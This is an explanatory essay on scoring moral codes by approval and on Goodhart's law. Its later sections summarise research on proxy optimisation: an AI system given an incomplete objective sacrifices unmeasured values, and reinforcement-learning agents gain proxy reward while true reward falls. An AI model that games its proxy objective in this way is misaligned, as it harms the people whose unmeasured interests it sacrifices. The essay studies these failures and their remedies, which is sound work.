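# Scoring a morality by approval or satisfaction, and what happens when the score becomes the goal

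## What it means to score a morality

A morality, or moral code, is a set of rules and values for conduct that a society or a person accepts or could accept. People have proposed judging a code, or the policies and persons it covers, by one number: the share of a population who approve, an average satisfaction score, or a calculated sum of welfare. Whether such a number can measure moral quality is partly a question in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. It is also partly a practical question, because a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once someone uses it as a target (Goodhart's law).

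If 90% of the members of one society approve of their own moral code and 60% do in another, the gap could have many causes other than the first code being better. Members of the first society may never have met anyone who lives differently, or they may be afraid to answer a pollster honestly. Their code may require very little of them, or the dissenting 10% may be the people whom everyone else treats as servants. In both societies, people learned what deserves approval from the code they are rating, so high approval may show little more than that the code was taught thoroughly.

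The make-up of the population also affects the score. Suppose the 60% society contains two religious communities, and the larger one accepts the official code while the smaller one rejects it and lives by its own. If a border is drawn between them, each becomes a society with 100% approval, although nobody's beliefs or behavior have changed. Such a split is plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* (2002) points out that a large and mixed society may have no single code that all its members regard as most important.

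A real survey shows how hard such ratings are to interpret. Pew Research Center's *Americans Especially Likely to View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026) reports a 2025 survey in which more than 30,000 people in 25 countries rated the morality and ethics of others in their country. The United States was the only country where more adults called their compatriots' morals bad (53%) than good (47%). Canada and Indonesia tied for the highest rating, at 92% good, according to the Indian news site ThePrint. Yet Canadians and Indonesians hold very different moral codes. In the same survey, 93% of Indonesian adults called homosexuality morally unacceptable, compared with 15% of Canadians. For drinking alcohol the figures were 83% and 10%, and for abortion 93% and 19%. If the 92% measured the quality of a moral code, the two codes would have to be equally good despite these differences.

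A more modest reading is that people were judging how well their neighbours live up to local standards, and that their answers partly reflected politics. Among Democrats and Democratic leaners, 60% rated fellow Americans as morally bad, compared with 46% of Republicans and Republican leaners. In more than half of the countries, people who did not support the governing party were particularly likely to think badly of their fellow citizens. Pew Research Center had never asked the question before and does not claim to know why the American figure is so low.

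### What people rate, and how

The survey asked about people, and a rating of people is easily mistaken for a rating of their moral code. Most American adults think badly of each other's morals, yet nine in ten say that a married person who has an affair does wrong, so the rule against affairs has overwhelming support. Rating an action is different from rating a person or a code. Someone can approve of a rule against lying, approve of a particular lie that saved a life, and still think the liar is a bad person. A policy counts as an action here because it is something a government does, and people can approve or disapprove of it whatever they think of the government's principles.

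The scores also differ in kind. An approval rating is either the share of a group who approve or the average of their approval scores, and even these two measures can rank the two societies in opposite orders. Suppose members rate their code from 0 to 10, and anything above 5 counts as approval. In the 90% society, nine in ten members give a 6 and the rest give 0, for an average of 5.4. In the 60% society, six in ten give a 10 and the rest give 4, for a higher average of 7.6.

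A satisfaction score is a person's own rating of how satisfied they are with life as a whole or with a service, and it need not involve any moral judgement. A slaveholder may be very satisfied with life under a code that he privately thinks unjust, and a volunteer nurse in an epidemic may be miserable under a code that she admires. To calculate welfare, an analyst adds up the benefits and harms to everyone affected, without needing anyone's opinion of the code. The total includes people a pollster would not have asked, and counting them can change the result considerably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes moralities that rank loyalty to the group above avoiding harm, so that a loyal act may not count as immoral even when it seriously harms innocent outsiders. Such a code could easily reach 90% approval among insiders. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, who put preventing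 harm first, criticised actual moralities on this ground.

### Two senses of "morality"

Scoring a morality is difficult partly because the word has two senses. *Morality* (Barrett, 2026) includes both when it defines the subject as what is, "or is considered to be", right or wrong. In its descriptive sense, "morality" refers to a code that a society, group or individual actually accepts, as when an anthropologist reports on the morality of a people she has studied. In its normative sense, it refers to the code that all rational people would put forward under stated conditions, such as full information or impartiality. Philosophers disagree about what those conditions are and about whether any code would meet them.

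An anthropologist can describe a moral code in full without concluding anything about how she herself should behave, but someone who accepts an account of morality in the normative sense has to regard some conduct as immoral, perhaps including conduct that tempts her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws an analogy with the word "food", which can mean what people regard as food, including some indigestible things and excluding many nutritious ones, or what they would regard as food if they were rational and fully informed. By the same reasoning, it may be that no society has ever put forward morality in the normative sense, and that every actual code is defective.

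The figures of 90% and 60% measure how firmly a code has taken hold, which is a fact about morality in the descriptive sense. Concluding that the code is good requires a further premise. *What is Metaethics?*, an introductory essay, separates the question "What is right?" from the question "What do people think is right?" and warns against confusing them, though it allows that the answer to one can inform the other.

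Some philosophers reject the normative sense. Relativists such as Gilbert Harman, Edward Westermarck and Jesse Prinz hold that the actual moralities of societies or individuals are the only moralities there are. This does not automatically rank the 90% society higher, since a relativist may deny that there is any neutral standpoint from which to compare the two. David Wong, who also calls himself a relativist, ranks moralities by how well they perform functions such as promoting cooperation and reducing harm. On his view, an approval rating would matter only as a sign of whether the code was performing those functions.

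### Evidence or ingredient

Everything else depends on which of two accounts of approval and moral quality we choose. On the first, approval is evidence. The code is good or bad for some other reason, and people's approval is fallible testimony about it, just as engineers can be confident in a bridge that then falls down. On the second, approval is constitutive, meaning that it is what makes the code good. A song's popularity likewise consists in people liking it, so it makes no sense to say that everyone likes the song but is wrong about its being popular.

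If approval is evidence that a moral code is good, its strength depends on how much more likely a good code is than a bad one to get a 90% rating. Suppose eight in ten good codes reach 90%, and so do seven in ten bad ones, because most children grow up approving of whatever their parents taught them. Someone who thought a code equally likely to be good or bad before seeing its 90% rating should then put the chance that it is good at 8/(8 + 7), or about 53%, which is barely higher than before. If only one in ten bad codes reached 90%, the same rating would raise the chance to 8/(8 + 1), or about 89%. We therefore need some idea of how the raters came to approve of a code to interpret its rating.

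Simple subjectivism, the plainest version of the constitutive account, holds that "this code is good" reports a psychological fact, either that the speaker approves of the code or that most people in the speaker's society do. Applied to the 90% society, the first version implies that nine members in ten speak truly when they call the code good, and that the tenth also speaks truly when he calls it bad. The second version implies that the tenth member is wrong, though his mistake is about his neighbours' opinions. It also implies that a reformer who calls her society's code unjust is saying something false until she has persuaded a majority. Neither version ranks a code with 90% approval above one with 60%. Both have majority approval, so both count as good. To rank them, a subjectivist has to defend the further claim that goodness comes in degrees and grows with the share who approve.

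G. E. Moore, the British philosopher who did most to challenge these views, thought that subjectivism could not account for disagreement. If one person reports approving of an act and another reports disapproving of it, both reports can be true, so the two have not contradicted each other. Moore's *Ethics* (1912) adds that, since people do have opposite feelings about the same action, the same action would quite often be both right and wrong. Defining right by the feelings of a majority of all mankind, past and future, would remove that contradiction. Moore answered that a man can be sure an act is right while having no idea what most of mankind feels about it, so thinking an act right cannot be the same as thinking that most of mankind approves of it. A later school, the emotivists, avoided the objection about disagreement by holding that moral judgements express feelings, as a cheer does,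 instead of reporting them, and that expressions can clash. On their view, a poll of moral judgements counts expressions of feeling and measures no further property of the code.

Ideal-observer theory still ties morality to approval, but it counts only the approval of an ideal observer. In Roderick Firth's 1952 version, a moral claim is true if such an observer would react in the right way to the thing in question. According to a summary from EPFL, the Swiss technical university, the observer is omniscient about non-moral facts, omnipercipient (able to picture all those facts vividly), disinterested, dispassionate, consistent, and otherwise normal. The omniscience is limited to non-moral facts because it would be circular to define moral facts by the reactions of someone who already knew them. Richard Brandt proposed a related test based on the moral code that fully rational people would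 support for a society they expected to live in.

On this theory the 90% may be wrong. The theory scores a morality by idealised approval, the approval people would give if they were fully informed and thinking clearly, so actual ratings are only as good as the raters' resemblance to the ideal observer. If they support a punishment because they falsely believe that it deters crime, their support counts for little. The theory also deals better with disagreement. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that Firth's account can explain disagreement because it is absolute as well as dispositional. On that account, both parties are talking about how the same kind of observer would react, and they cannot both be right. But nobody can check how such an observer would react, because no human being is omniscient, and it is hard even to imagine how an omniscient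 person would feel about a moral code. Two ideal observers might also disagree, and then the theory would give no single answer about the 90% society.

Moral realism, in the usual sense, holds that moral claims refer to facts that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the label more broadly, for anyone who thinks there is a code that all rational people would endorse.) For a realist in the usual sense, approval can only be evidence that a code is right, and a code with 90% approval may be thoroughly bad. Realists can differ on how much that evidence is worth. Natural law theorists believe that any rational person, even in a society with a defective code, can know the general kinds of action that morality forbids and requires. A realist who accepts this has a reason to take wide and uncoerced agreement seriously. A realist who thinks that upbringing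 and self-interest easily corrupt moral judgement has much less reason to do so.

### Two old arguments against approval as the standard

The best-known challenge to the constitutive account comes from Plato's *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro tells Socrates that the holy is what is dear to the gods. Socrates replies that the gods quarrel, so the same act may please Zeus and anger Cronus, and would then be both holy and unholy. They amend the definition to say that the holy is what all the gods love, which in the terms used here raises the required approval rating to 100%. Socrates then asks his famous question, whether the gods love the holy because it is holy or it is holy because they love it.

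Euthyphro chooses the first answer, that the gods love holy acts because they are holy, but this contradicts his definition. A thing is loved because someone loves it. If the gods love an act because it is holy, its holiness explains their love and so cannot consist in being loved. Euthyphro has described something that happens to holy things without saying what holiness is. On the second answer, an act is holy just because the gods love it, but then they seem to have no reason to love that act rather than its opposite. The dilemma does not depend on religion. According to a translator's note in *The Euthyphro*, the Greek word for "holy" was also a common term of praise with an ethical content of its own, and we can replace the gods with the members of the 90% society. If they approve of their code because it protects children and keeps the peace, those features seem to make it good. If they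 approve for no reason, it is hard to see why their approval should matter.

Defenders of the constitutive account usually reply that approval can have reasons without those reasons being moral facts. A joke makes people laugh because of its timing and wording, yet being funny may be nothing more than a tendency to make people laugh. Similarly, an ideal observer might disapprove of cruelty because it hurts, while the wrongness of cruelty consists in that disapproval. If so, Euthyphro gave in too early. This reply works well for ideal-observer theory, where information and impartiality constrain what the observer can approve of. It is much weaker for the approval of a raw majority, whose reasons may be ignorance or fear. A realist will still ask why the pain isn't enough to make cruelty wrong without an observer.

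Moore's open-question argument concerns the meaning of words. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, Moore (1903) observed that however someone defines "good", we can still sensibly ask whether the thing so defined is good. His main example was the definition of "good" as what we desire to desire. We can grant that we desire to desire something and still wonder whether it is good, so the two notions must differ. He made the same point about "pleasant" and "approved". If "good" meant "approved by most members of society", then anyone who asked "Most people approve of this code, but is it good?" would be asking whether most people approve of what most people approve of, which is plainly not what they want to know.

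The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* (2005) gives two standard objections to Moore's argument. The first is the paradox of analysis: any correct definition will look uninformative once we grasp it, so if Moore's argument worked, it would rule out every definition, including correct ones. Moore could answer that with other words, we do come to see on reflection that the definition told us nothing new, but with "good" we never do. The second objection is that two words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same property. "Water" and "H2O" differ in meaning, and for a long time one could sensibly ask whether water was H2O, but they are the same stuff. Goodness might likewise be identical with some kind of approval. Moore's defenders can reply that "water" already meant something like "whatever the underlying structure of the stuff in lakes and rivers turns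 out to be", which left chemists to discover the structure, and that the meaning of "good" leaves nothing similar to discover.

That last exchange is still unresolved, which limits the argument. The argument is strong against the claim that "good" simply means "approved of", but much weaker against the claim that goodness turns out to be idealised approval. It does not count against the evidence account, since Moore himself allowed that everything we desire to desire might in fact be good.

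### When an approval rating is a proxy

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of something else they care about. For a realist, an approval rating is a proxy for the quality of a moral code, which can't be measured. For an ideal-observer theorist, it is a proxy for idealised approval, which no pollster can collect. But for a subjectivist who has decided that goodness grows with the share of society that approves, that share is the moral quality itself, not a proxy for it. A survey of a thousand people might still be a proxy for the opinion of the whole society, and sampling error could make it inaccurate.

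The difference matters in practice when the government of the 60% society tries to reach 90%. It could repeal a harmful rule, fill the schools with propaganda, or expel a large part of the dissenting 40%. A realist or an ideal-observer theorist can say that the repeal may have improved the code, while propaganda and expulsion have only raised the rating. The subjectivist has to count all three as equal moral improvements.

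## When maximising a proxy makes things worse

Suppose the government that wants to raise approval from 60% to 90% first repeals its harmful rules, which improves both the code and its rating. It then turns to propaganda, which improves only the rating. Finally, it closes the courts that protect minorities and spends the savings on more propaganda, so the rating rises while the code gets worse. This last stage is proxy failure, in which raising the proxy lowers the value it stood for. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to work out when such a campaign will reach this stage.

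The worry comes from monetary policy. In the 1970s, central banks targeted certain measures of the money supply because those measures had moved predictably with the rest of the economy. In a recollection that a central banking blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart explains that the oil shock and other disturbances of 1973–74 might have weakened these relationships anyway, but the worst breakdowns seemed to occur in the ones the authorities had picked as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he proposed, as a "humorous, throwaway line", that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that Goodhart meant genuine regularities, not coincidences. They depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected, so they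 may not survive if those institutions change.

Most people now quote a different version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They usually credit it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who used it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces the rewording to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and credits Strathern with making it popular. Both versions are about the measure, and neither implies that the thing measured gets worse. A government could greatly improve its moral code in pursuit of approval, even if its approval poll stopped being a good measure of the code.

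### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimisation can break the statistical link between a goal and its proxy: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. It notes that several often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart arises because every score contains some error. Suppose a foundation ranks a large number of moral codes by average approval. The true quality of the codes follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each score equals quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, also with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have a variance of 2, and half of that comes from error. A code that scores 3 therefore has an expected quality of only 1.5, because on average half of an unusually high score is luck. In general,

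expected quality = score × (variance of quality) ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error).

If the error had a variance of 3, the same score of 3 would imply an expected quality of 0.75. Polling more people reduces sampling error, but not error that all the raters share, such as a fondness for the code that comes from their schooling. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure, but it is fairly mild. With an error variance of 1, a code that scores 3 still has a higher expected quality than one that scores 2 (1.5 against 1). It therefore makes sense for the foundation to pick the top scorer, though it should expect the code's quality to be lower than its score.

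Extremal Goodhart occurs when very high scores arise in conditions unlike those in which anyone checked the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can handle. Suppose researchers find that approval tracks quality in societies where 40% to 80% of people approve of their moral code and everyone can complain freely. Societies with 99% approval may mostly be places where the police punish dissent, so the relationship there could be quite different. Even if a single relationship holds everywhere, it might be a curve that looks straight between 40% and 80%, and extending that line to 99% would give the wrong answer.

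In causal Goodhart, the person pursuing the goal breaks its link to the proxy by intervening. Suppose fair laws produce favourable news reports, and those reports produce approval. If the government starts dictating the news, approval no longer depends on the laws. The government could also falsify the poll. Or it could act on something that causes both approval and quality, such as schooling. That might well raise both, but once everyone has had the same schooling, the remaining differences in approval between districts will be less useful for judging the quality of local rules.

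Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with aims of their own. If the foundation promises to promote whichever code wins the most approval, a sect can draft a code of popular rules with one obscure clause that gives the sect the common land. Manheim and Garrabrant connect such cases with Campbell's law, the principle that people try harder to corrupt a social indicator the more decisions depend on it. They use the term "cobra effect" for cases where rewards cause the same trouble, after a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that supposedly led people to breed the snakes. Similarly, if a government pays provincial governors according to local approval, the governors may intimidate the respondents.

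To tell whether quality will fall, we also need to know what the government gives up to raise the rating.

### Maximising with limited resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models those sacrifices explicitly. The paper is about a designer who gives an AI system an incomplete description of what she wants, but the mathematics applies to anyone who pursues an incomplete measure. In the model, a state of the world is a list of features, and increasing any of them makes the world better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another, and each feature has a minimum value. True utility depends on all the features, while the proxy depends on only some of them. An optimiser changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as resources allow.

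Their first theorem is that, if this process settles into a final state, every feature the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. To prove this, suppose an omitted feature were still above its minimum in the final state. The optimiser could reduce it slightly, which would free resources without affecting the proxy, and spend those resources on a feature the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so it could not have been at its maximum.

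One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four numbers can add up to no more than 100. Suppose also that none of them can fall below zero. The best possible total is then 20, with 5 of each. If the designers maximise only revenue and engagement, because well-being and diversity are harder to measure, those two rise to about 7.07 each, the other two fall to zero, and the total is about 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, total value rose at first, levelled off and then dropped quickly. It ended below its starting point whichever two features they put into the proxy.

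Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving the omitted features to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal", since those features might matter very little. They therefore propose a condition, called Compactness, under which harm is guaranteed. It requires that, for any level of utility, however low, the set of states that reach at least that level within the resource limit is compact, which roughly means that the set includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. In other words, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that either exceeds the resource limit or is worse than the chosen level. They prove that, when Compactness holds and an omitted feature can fall far enough, maximising an incomplete proxy pushes true utility below any chosen level.

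One of the reviews that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published alongside *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) gives the theorem roughly as follows: an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if some arbitrarily bad region of the space exists. That proviso makes the theorem less surprising than it first looks, and the theorem doesn't establish whether such a region exists in any real case.

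### Neth's example and his two conditions

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*), keeps the model but replaces the condition. He uses it partly to explain why value capture, in which a simplified version of a value takes over someone's reasoning, is so often bad.

His example has two features, x and y, which he suggests thinking of as happiness and beauty. For a moral code, x could be peace and prosperity among insiders, and y could be the fair treatment of outsiders. A poll of insiders would reflect only x. True value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and neither feature can be negative. A state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20, so each further unit of a feature uses up twice as much of that limit as the one before.

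The best feasible state divides resources equally. Then 2ˣ = 2ʸ = 10, so each feature is about 3.32 and the total is about 6.64. An optimiser that maximises only x reduces y to 0. Since 2⁰ = 1, that leaves 19 for 2ˣ, so x and the total are both about 4.25. Suppose the society starts at (3, 3) and its government uses up spare resources before sacrificing anything.

| Stage | x | y | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
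| Starting point | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Total back to where it began | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| x at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Best feasible state, for comparison | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

At first, pursuing the proxy works very well, and the government gets very close to the best possible total. The last stretch makes things much worse, because it gives up 2 units of y for a quarter of a unit of x. But if the society had started at (2, 2), with a total of 4, pursuing only x in the same way would have left it slightly better off, at 4.25.

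Neth uses the start at (2, 2) to show that Compactness is too weak. The example satisfies Compactness, yet maximising the proxy improves on the starting point because y can't fall below 0. If outsiders could be treated much worse, so that y could drop to −10, the total would end at about −5.7, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts. The theorem therefore describes what would happen if the minimum were low enough, which it may not be.

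Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a lower bound. Suppose we measure true value by rescaling x + y to lie between 0 and 1, keeping the states in the same order. The best state is still (3.32, 3.32), and maximising x still leads away from it. But every state now has a utility of at least 0, so the set of feasible states with at least that utility is unbounded, and Compactness fails. It seems clear to Neth that proxies can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He adds that unbounded utility functions cause their own problems in decisions under uncertainty.

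He suggests two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state that maximises true utility has at least one feature that the proxy omits above its minimum. Maximising the proxy drives all the omitted features to their minimum, so under this condition it cannot lead to the best state. The example satisfies Minimal Balance, because y is 3.32 in the best state. This doesn't show that the proxy does harm, because a state can fall short of the best possible one and still be much better than the present one.

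Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the status quo. Maximising the proxy must then leave the society worse off than it was at the start. The condition holds at (3, 3), where the total is 6, because no state with y = 0 has a total above 4.25. It fails at (2, 2), where the total is only 4.

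Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. Given the theorem about omitted features, the conclusion needs only the further assumption that reducing one of them to its minimum would be worse than leaving things alone, so it matters how often that assumption is true. Neth defends it by saying that the world is at least somewhat well-rounded, and he compares it with Chesterton's fence, the advice not to remove a fence until you know why somebody put it up. This defence is persuasive for a tolerably decent society, but much less so for one that already treats outsiders as badly as it can, because the omitted feature can't fall any further. If the starting point is (2, 0), for example, maximising x more than doubles the total.

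Both conditions have the advantage of assuming less about measurement than Compactness does. Compactness requires a numerical scale for utility on which only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature. Actual Balance requires only an ordering of states from better to worse, which can be incomplete, and Minimal Balance requires only that there be a fact about which states are best. So someone who doubts that moral quality can be measured numerically can still accept Neth's argument against maximising a numerical proxy for it.

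Where numbers are available, he proposes two measures of the damage. Ideal proxy loss is the best attainable utility minus the utility that results from maximising the proxy, or about 2.40 in the example. Finding out and pursuing what really matters is worthwhile if doing so uses up less utility than that. Actual proxy loss is the utility of the status quo minus the utility that results from maximising the proxy. It is 1.75 starting from (3, 3) and −0.25 starting from (2, 2), where the negative sign means a gain.

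So far the proxy has been what Neth calls a subset proxy, made up of some of the things we care about. Approval doesn't quite fit this model. For a moral realist, it is not an ingredient of a good code, and we consult it because we expect it to accompany quality. Neth calls this a correlated proxy. His version of the theorem still applies, because the proof only requires the proxy to rise with whatever it measures. If approval and quality both use up resources, maximising approval drives quality to its minimum. This result depends on the government being able to win approval without improving the code. If better laws were the only way to win approval, approval could not rise unless quality did too.

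### Useless or harmful

Pushing some proxies further achieves nothing but does no harm. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model the score as quality plus error, as in the regressional case, and examine what happens to quality as we select higher and higher scores. They argue that whether a further push is useless or harmful depends mostly on the error's tail, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare.

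Suppose a code's score is its quality plus some error, and quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. One code scores 50. If its quality is 1, the error was 49, and if its quality is 0, the error was 50. The score is therefore evidence about quality only to the extent that an error of 49 is more likely than an error of 50, which depends on the tail of the error distribution.

With normally distributed errors of variance 1, an error of 49 is astronomically more likely than one of 50, so we can be confident that something scoring 50 has a quality close to 1. With exponentially distributed errors, each extra unit of error is less likely by the same factor, however large the error already is, so a score of 50 is no better evidence of high quality than a score of 5. If the average error is 0.5, expected quality levels off at about 0.66, and pursuing higher scores is a waste of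 effort. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this weak Goodhart.

Under a power law, large errors become rare so slowly that an error of 50 is almost as likely as one of 49. A score of 50 is then almost no evidence about quality, so expected quality is back near 0.5, the average for a code chosen at random. Expected quality would be higher at a more modest score, because quality could account for much of that score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the term strong Goodhart for this pattern, in which a higher score among the top scorers goes with lower quality. If quality has a thicker tail than the error, the result reverses, and the highest scores are strong evidence of exceptional quality.

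They also give a rough guide for errors with thick tails. If the correlation between score and quality is 0.9, selecting anything narrower than the top 49% can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995, and no opinion poll about morality is likely to come close to that.

In all these cases quality and error are independent, and when the goal is bounded, over-selection can at worst cancel the benefit of selecting. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the harm has no limit once the size of the error can depend on quality. If the error distribution has the thickest tails for the worst options, selecting for extreme scores selects terrible options, and expected quality falls towards minus infinity. Approval ratings could plausibly have this structure. A government with a cruel moral code needs propaganda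 more than one with a decent code does, and probably has fewer scruples about using it. Approval ratings may therefore overestimate the worst codes the most, in which case the highest approval rating in the world would be a bad sign.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study the case where quality and error are dependent. They find that when the two are jointly normal and quality varies more than error, quality keeps rising without limit as the score rises, even though the correlation between quality and score among top scorers shrinks to zero. They call this benign Goodhart. The score stops being a good measure, as in Strathern's version, but maximising it still raises quality. Dependence affects only how much quality rises with the score. If quality has a variance of 4 and error a variance of 1, expected quality is about 80% of a very high score when the two are independent, and about 71% when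 their covariance is 1, meaning that better codes also tend to be overrated.

Majka and El-Mhamdi then construct a case with thick-tailed errors in which the largest errors go with the lowest quality, so expected quality falls to its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the tail of the error is thinner, so tail thickness alone is not a reliable guide when error and quality are dependent. They call the effect "strong" only when quality falls to its minimum, so the 2024 example, in which quality returns to its average, counts as weak.

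A simulation in the 2024 paper shows that maximising a measure can give a poor result even when the measure correlates strongly with the true goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 simple recommendation algorithms at random and scored each one with a measure that underestimated how easily users become addicted to what they are shown. Across all the algorithms, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. The algorithm with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the highest true score was 56,539. They do not consider so simple a simulation compelling evidence about real systems. There is even less evidence about moral codes, because nobody can examine the errors in approval ratings without some independent measure of quality.

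### Three remedies

Neth thinks these results create a dilemma for anyone who wants to make decisions by maximising something. A utility function that captures everything we value is too complicated to write down, but maximising a narrower one that we can write down risks proxy failure. He applies this to cost-benefit analysis, effective altruism and policies that aim only at raising GDP, and considers three ways out of the dilemma.

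The first remedy is to give up measuring value and just keep one's preferences consistent. Decision theorists have proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if maximising some utility function. One axiom is transitivity: if you prefer a to b and b to c, you also prefer a to c. This remedy fails because a government that cares only about its approval rating can satisfy every axiom, and being consistent does not make its aims any better.

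A more promising idea is to change the proxy as circumstances change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a feature as the value gained from a small increase in it, relative to the resources the increase uses. In Neth's example, a unit of resources spent at (4, 2) produces four times as much value through y as through x. A government that switched its target from x to y at that point, and stopped when the two sensitivities were equal, would reach the best state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated switches like this bring improvement as long as the optimiser wastes nothing and does not move too fast for people to correct it.

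Another option is to freeze the omitted features. Starting from (3, 3), holding y at 3 while maximising x yields a total of 6.58, nearly the best possible. If the optimiser can freeze the other features and also keep revising the proxy to cover the most and least sensitive features, it eventually reaches the best state.

Neth objects that all this requires knowledge we lack, which is why we used a proxy in the first place. To calculate sensitivities we would have to measure true utility, and to freeze the omitted features we would have to know what they are. Using several proxies helps somewhat. For example, a government that polled outsiders as well as insiders would notice if outsiders were treated worse. It would still miss anything it hadn't thought to ask about or couldn't measure.

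Neth's third remedy, which he calls chill optimization, is to stop when things get worse, look for a better proxy and start again. This takes much less knowledge, since we only need to know whether true value is going up or down. In the example, a government that stopped at the first sign of decline would also end up at 6.58. Neth finds the idea plausible for public policy, but warns that a policy's effects may be delayed and hard to separate from those of unrelated events. If an epidemic strikes during the campaign for approval, the government might abandon a policy that was helping.

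Moral codes pose another problem, because propaganda can change the standards people use to judge whether their society is getting worse. If the 60% society teaches its members that outsiders deserve nothing, they may sincerely report that things are improving while y falls to zero. The signal to stop would have to come from people the propaganda had not reached, perhaps the outsiders.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a version of this remedy on simulated agents that learn to maximise a reward. They generated small artificial worlds, such as grids with rewards at various points, and gave each agent a proxy that differed to some degree from the true reward. True reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 runs. This is some evidence that proxy failure is common but not universal, although the percentage depends on the worlds and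 proxies they chose. Their explanation resembles the table above. At first an agent can move straight towards a higher proxy, which usually improves the true reward as well. Once it reaches the limit of what is possible, it can only raise the proxy further by moving along that limit, and this can lower the true reward.

Their stopping rule prevented the drop in every run, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the kind of world. This is because the rule halts the agent as soon as any true reward compatible with the proxy might start to fall, and most of the time the actual one would have kept rising. The rule also requires an upper limit on how far the proxy diverges from the true reward. If that limit is set too low, the rule may in the worst case do no better than unrestrained maximisation. For a moral code, someone would have to say in advance how far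 approval can diverge from quality, and it is hard to see how they would know.

### What the models leave out

Neth's conclusions are about the long run. The theorem puts no date on when the omitted features reach their minimum. It could take a year or a thousand years, and a government might lose an election or run out of money long before then. Approval could be a useful target for decades under Actual Balance. The model also gives the optimiser complete control over the world, while in practice other institutions would resist the sacrifice of what they exist to protect. Neth mentions this possibility but thinks it unwise to count on it.

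He also doesn't address how to weigh one person's welfare against another's, because he assumes that true utility already includes the right trade-offs. People who disagree about those trade-offs may disagree about whether the proxy has failed. If insiders' prosperity counted for ten times as much as outsiders' treatment, the state with y = 0 in his example would be much closer to the best one.

Neth's model has no other strategic agents, so it doesn't cover the sect with its obscure clause or the governors who intimidate respondents. It also leaves out the raters. The proxy is a fixed function of the state of the world, so the same conditions always produce the same score. Real people adapt to their circumstances. If they come to approve of conditions that once appalled them, a government's approval could rise without it changing anything. If they grow dissatisfied with conditions that once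 delighted them, the government would have to keep making sacrifices just to hold its rating steady.

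## Bentham's calculus of pleasure and the case against quantified ethics

Neth and the other modellers treat the true value of each state of the world as given. Philosophers had tried to calculate it long before them. Francis Hutcheson advertised "an Attempt to introduce a Mathematical Calculation in Subjects of Morality" on the title page of *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725).

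Hutcheson's basic formula is M = B × A, where M is the amount of public good a person produces, B is their benevolence and A is their ability. Dividing by ability gives B = M ÷ A, his measure of virtue. Suppose a merchant could do 100 units of good and does 20, while a labourer could do 10 and does 8. The merchant has done more good, but he scores 0.2 for virtue and the labourer scores 0.8. Hutcheson also corrects for self-interest. If the merchant acted partly for a private gain worth 10 units, his score falls to (20 − 10) ÷ 100, or 0.1. If helping cost the labourer 1 unit, his score rises to (8 + 1) ÷ 10, or 0.9. Anyone can reach a perfect score of 1 by doing all the good in their power. Hutcheson thought this joyful news "even to the lowest rank of Mankind", since it meant that poverty could not prevent anyone from achieving heroic virtue.

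He expected the method to look "extravagant and wild" at first, and he saw one of its limits. We can't see into each other's hearts, so we score benevolence by proxy, using outward marks such as the difficulties a person overcame. Someone with enough benevolence to overcome any difficulty may never meet one, and will then score too low.

Hutcheson rejected public approval as the standard of virtue. Some writers of his time made the opinions of one's country the first standard of virtue, and said that people do good because they love honour. He answered that honour presupposes a sense of virtue. People honour a sincere attempt to serve the public even when it fails, but not the useful treachery of an enemy they have bribed, so they must be responding to something besides usefulness.

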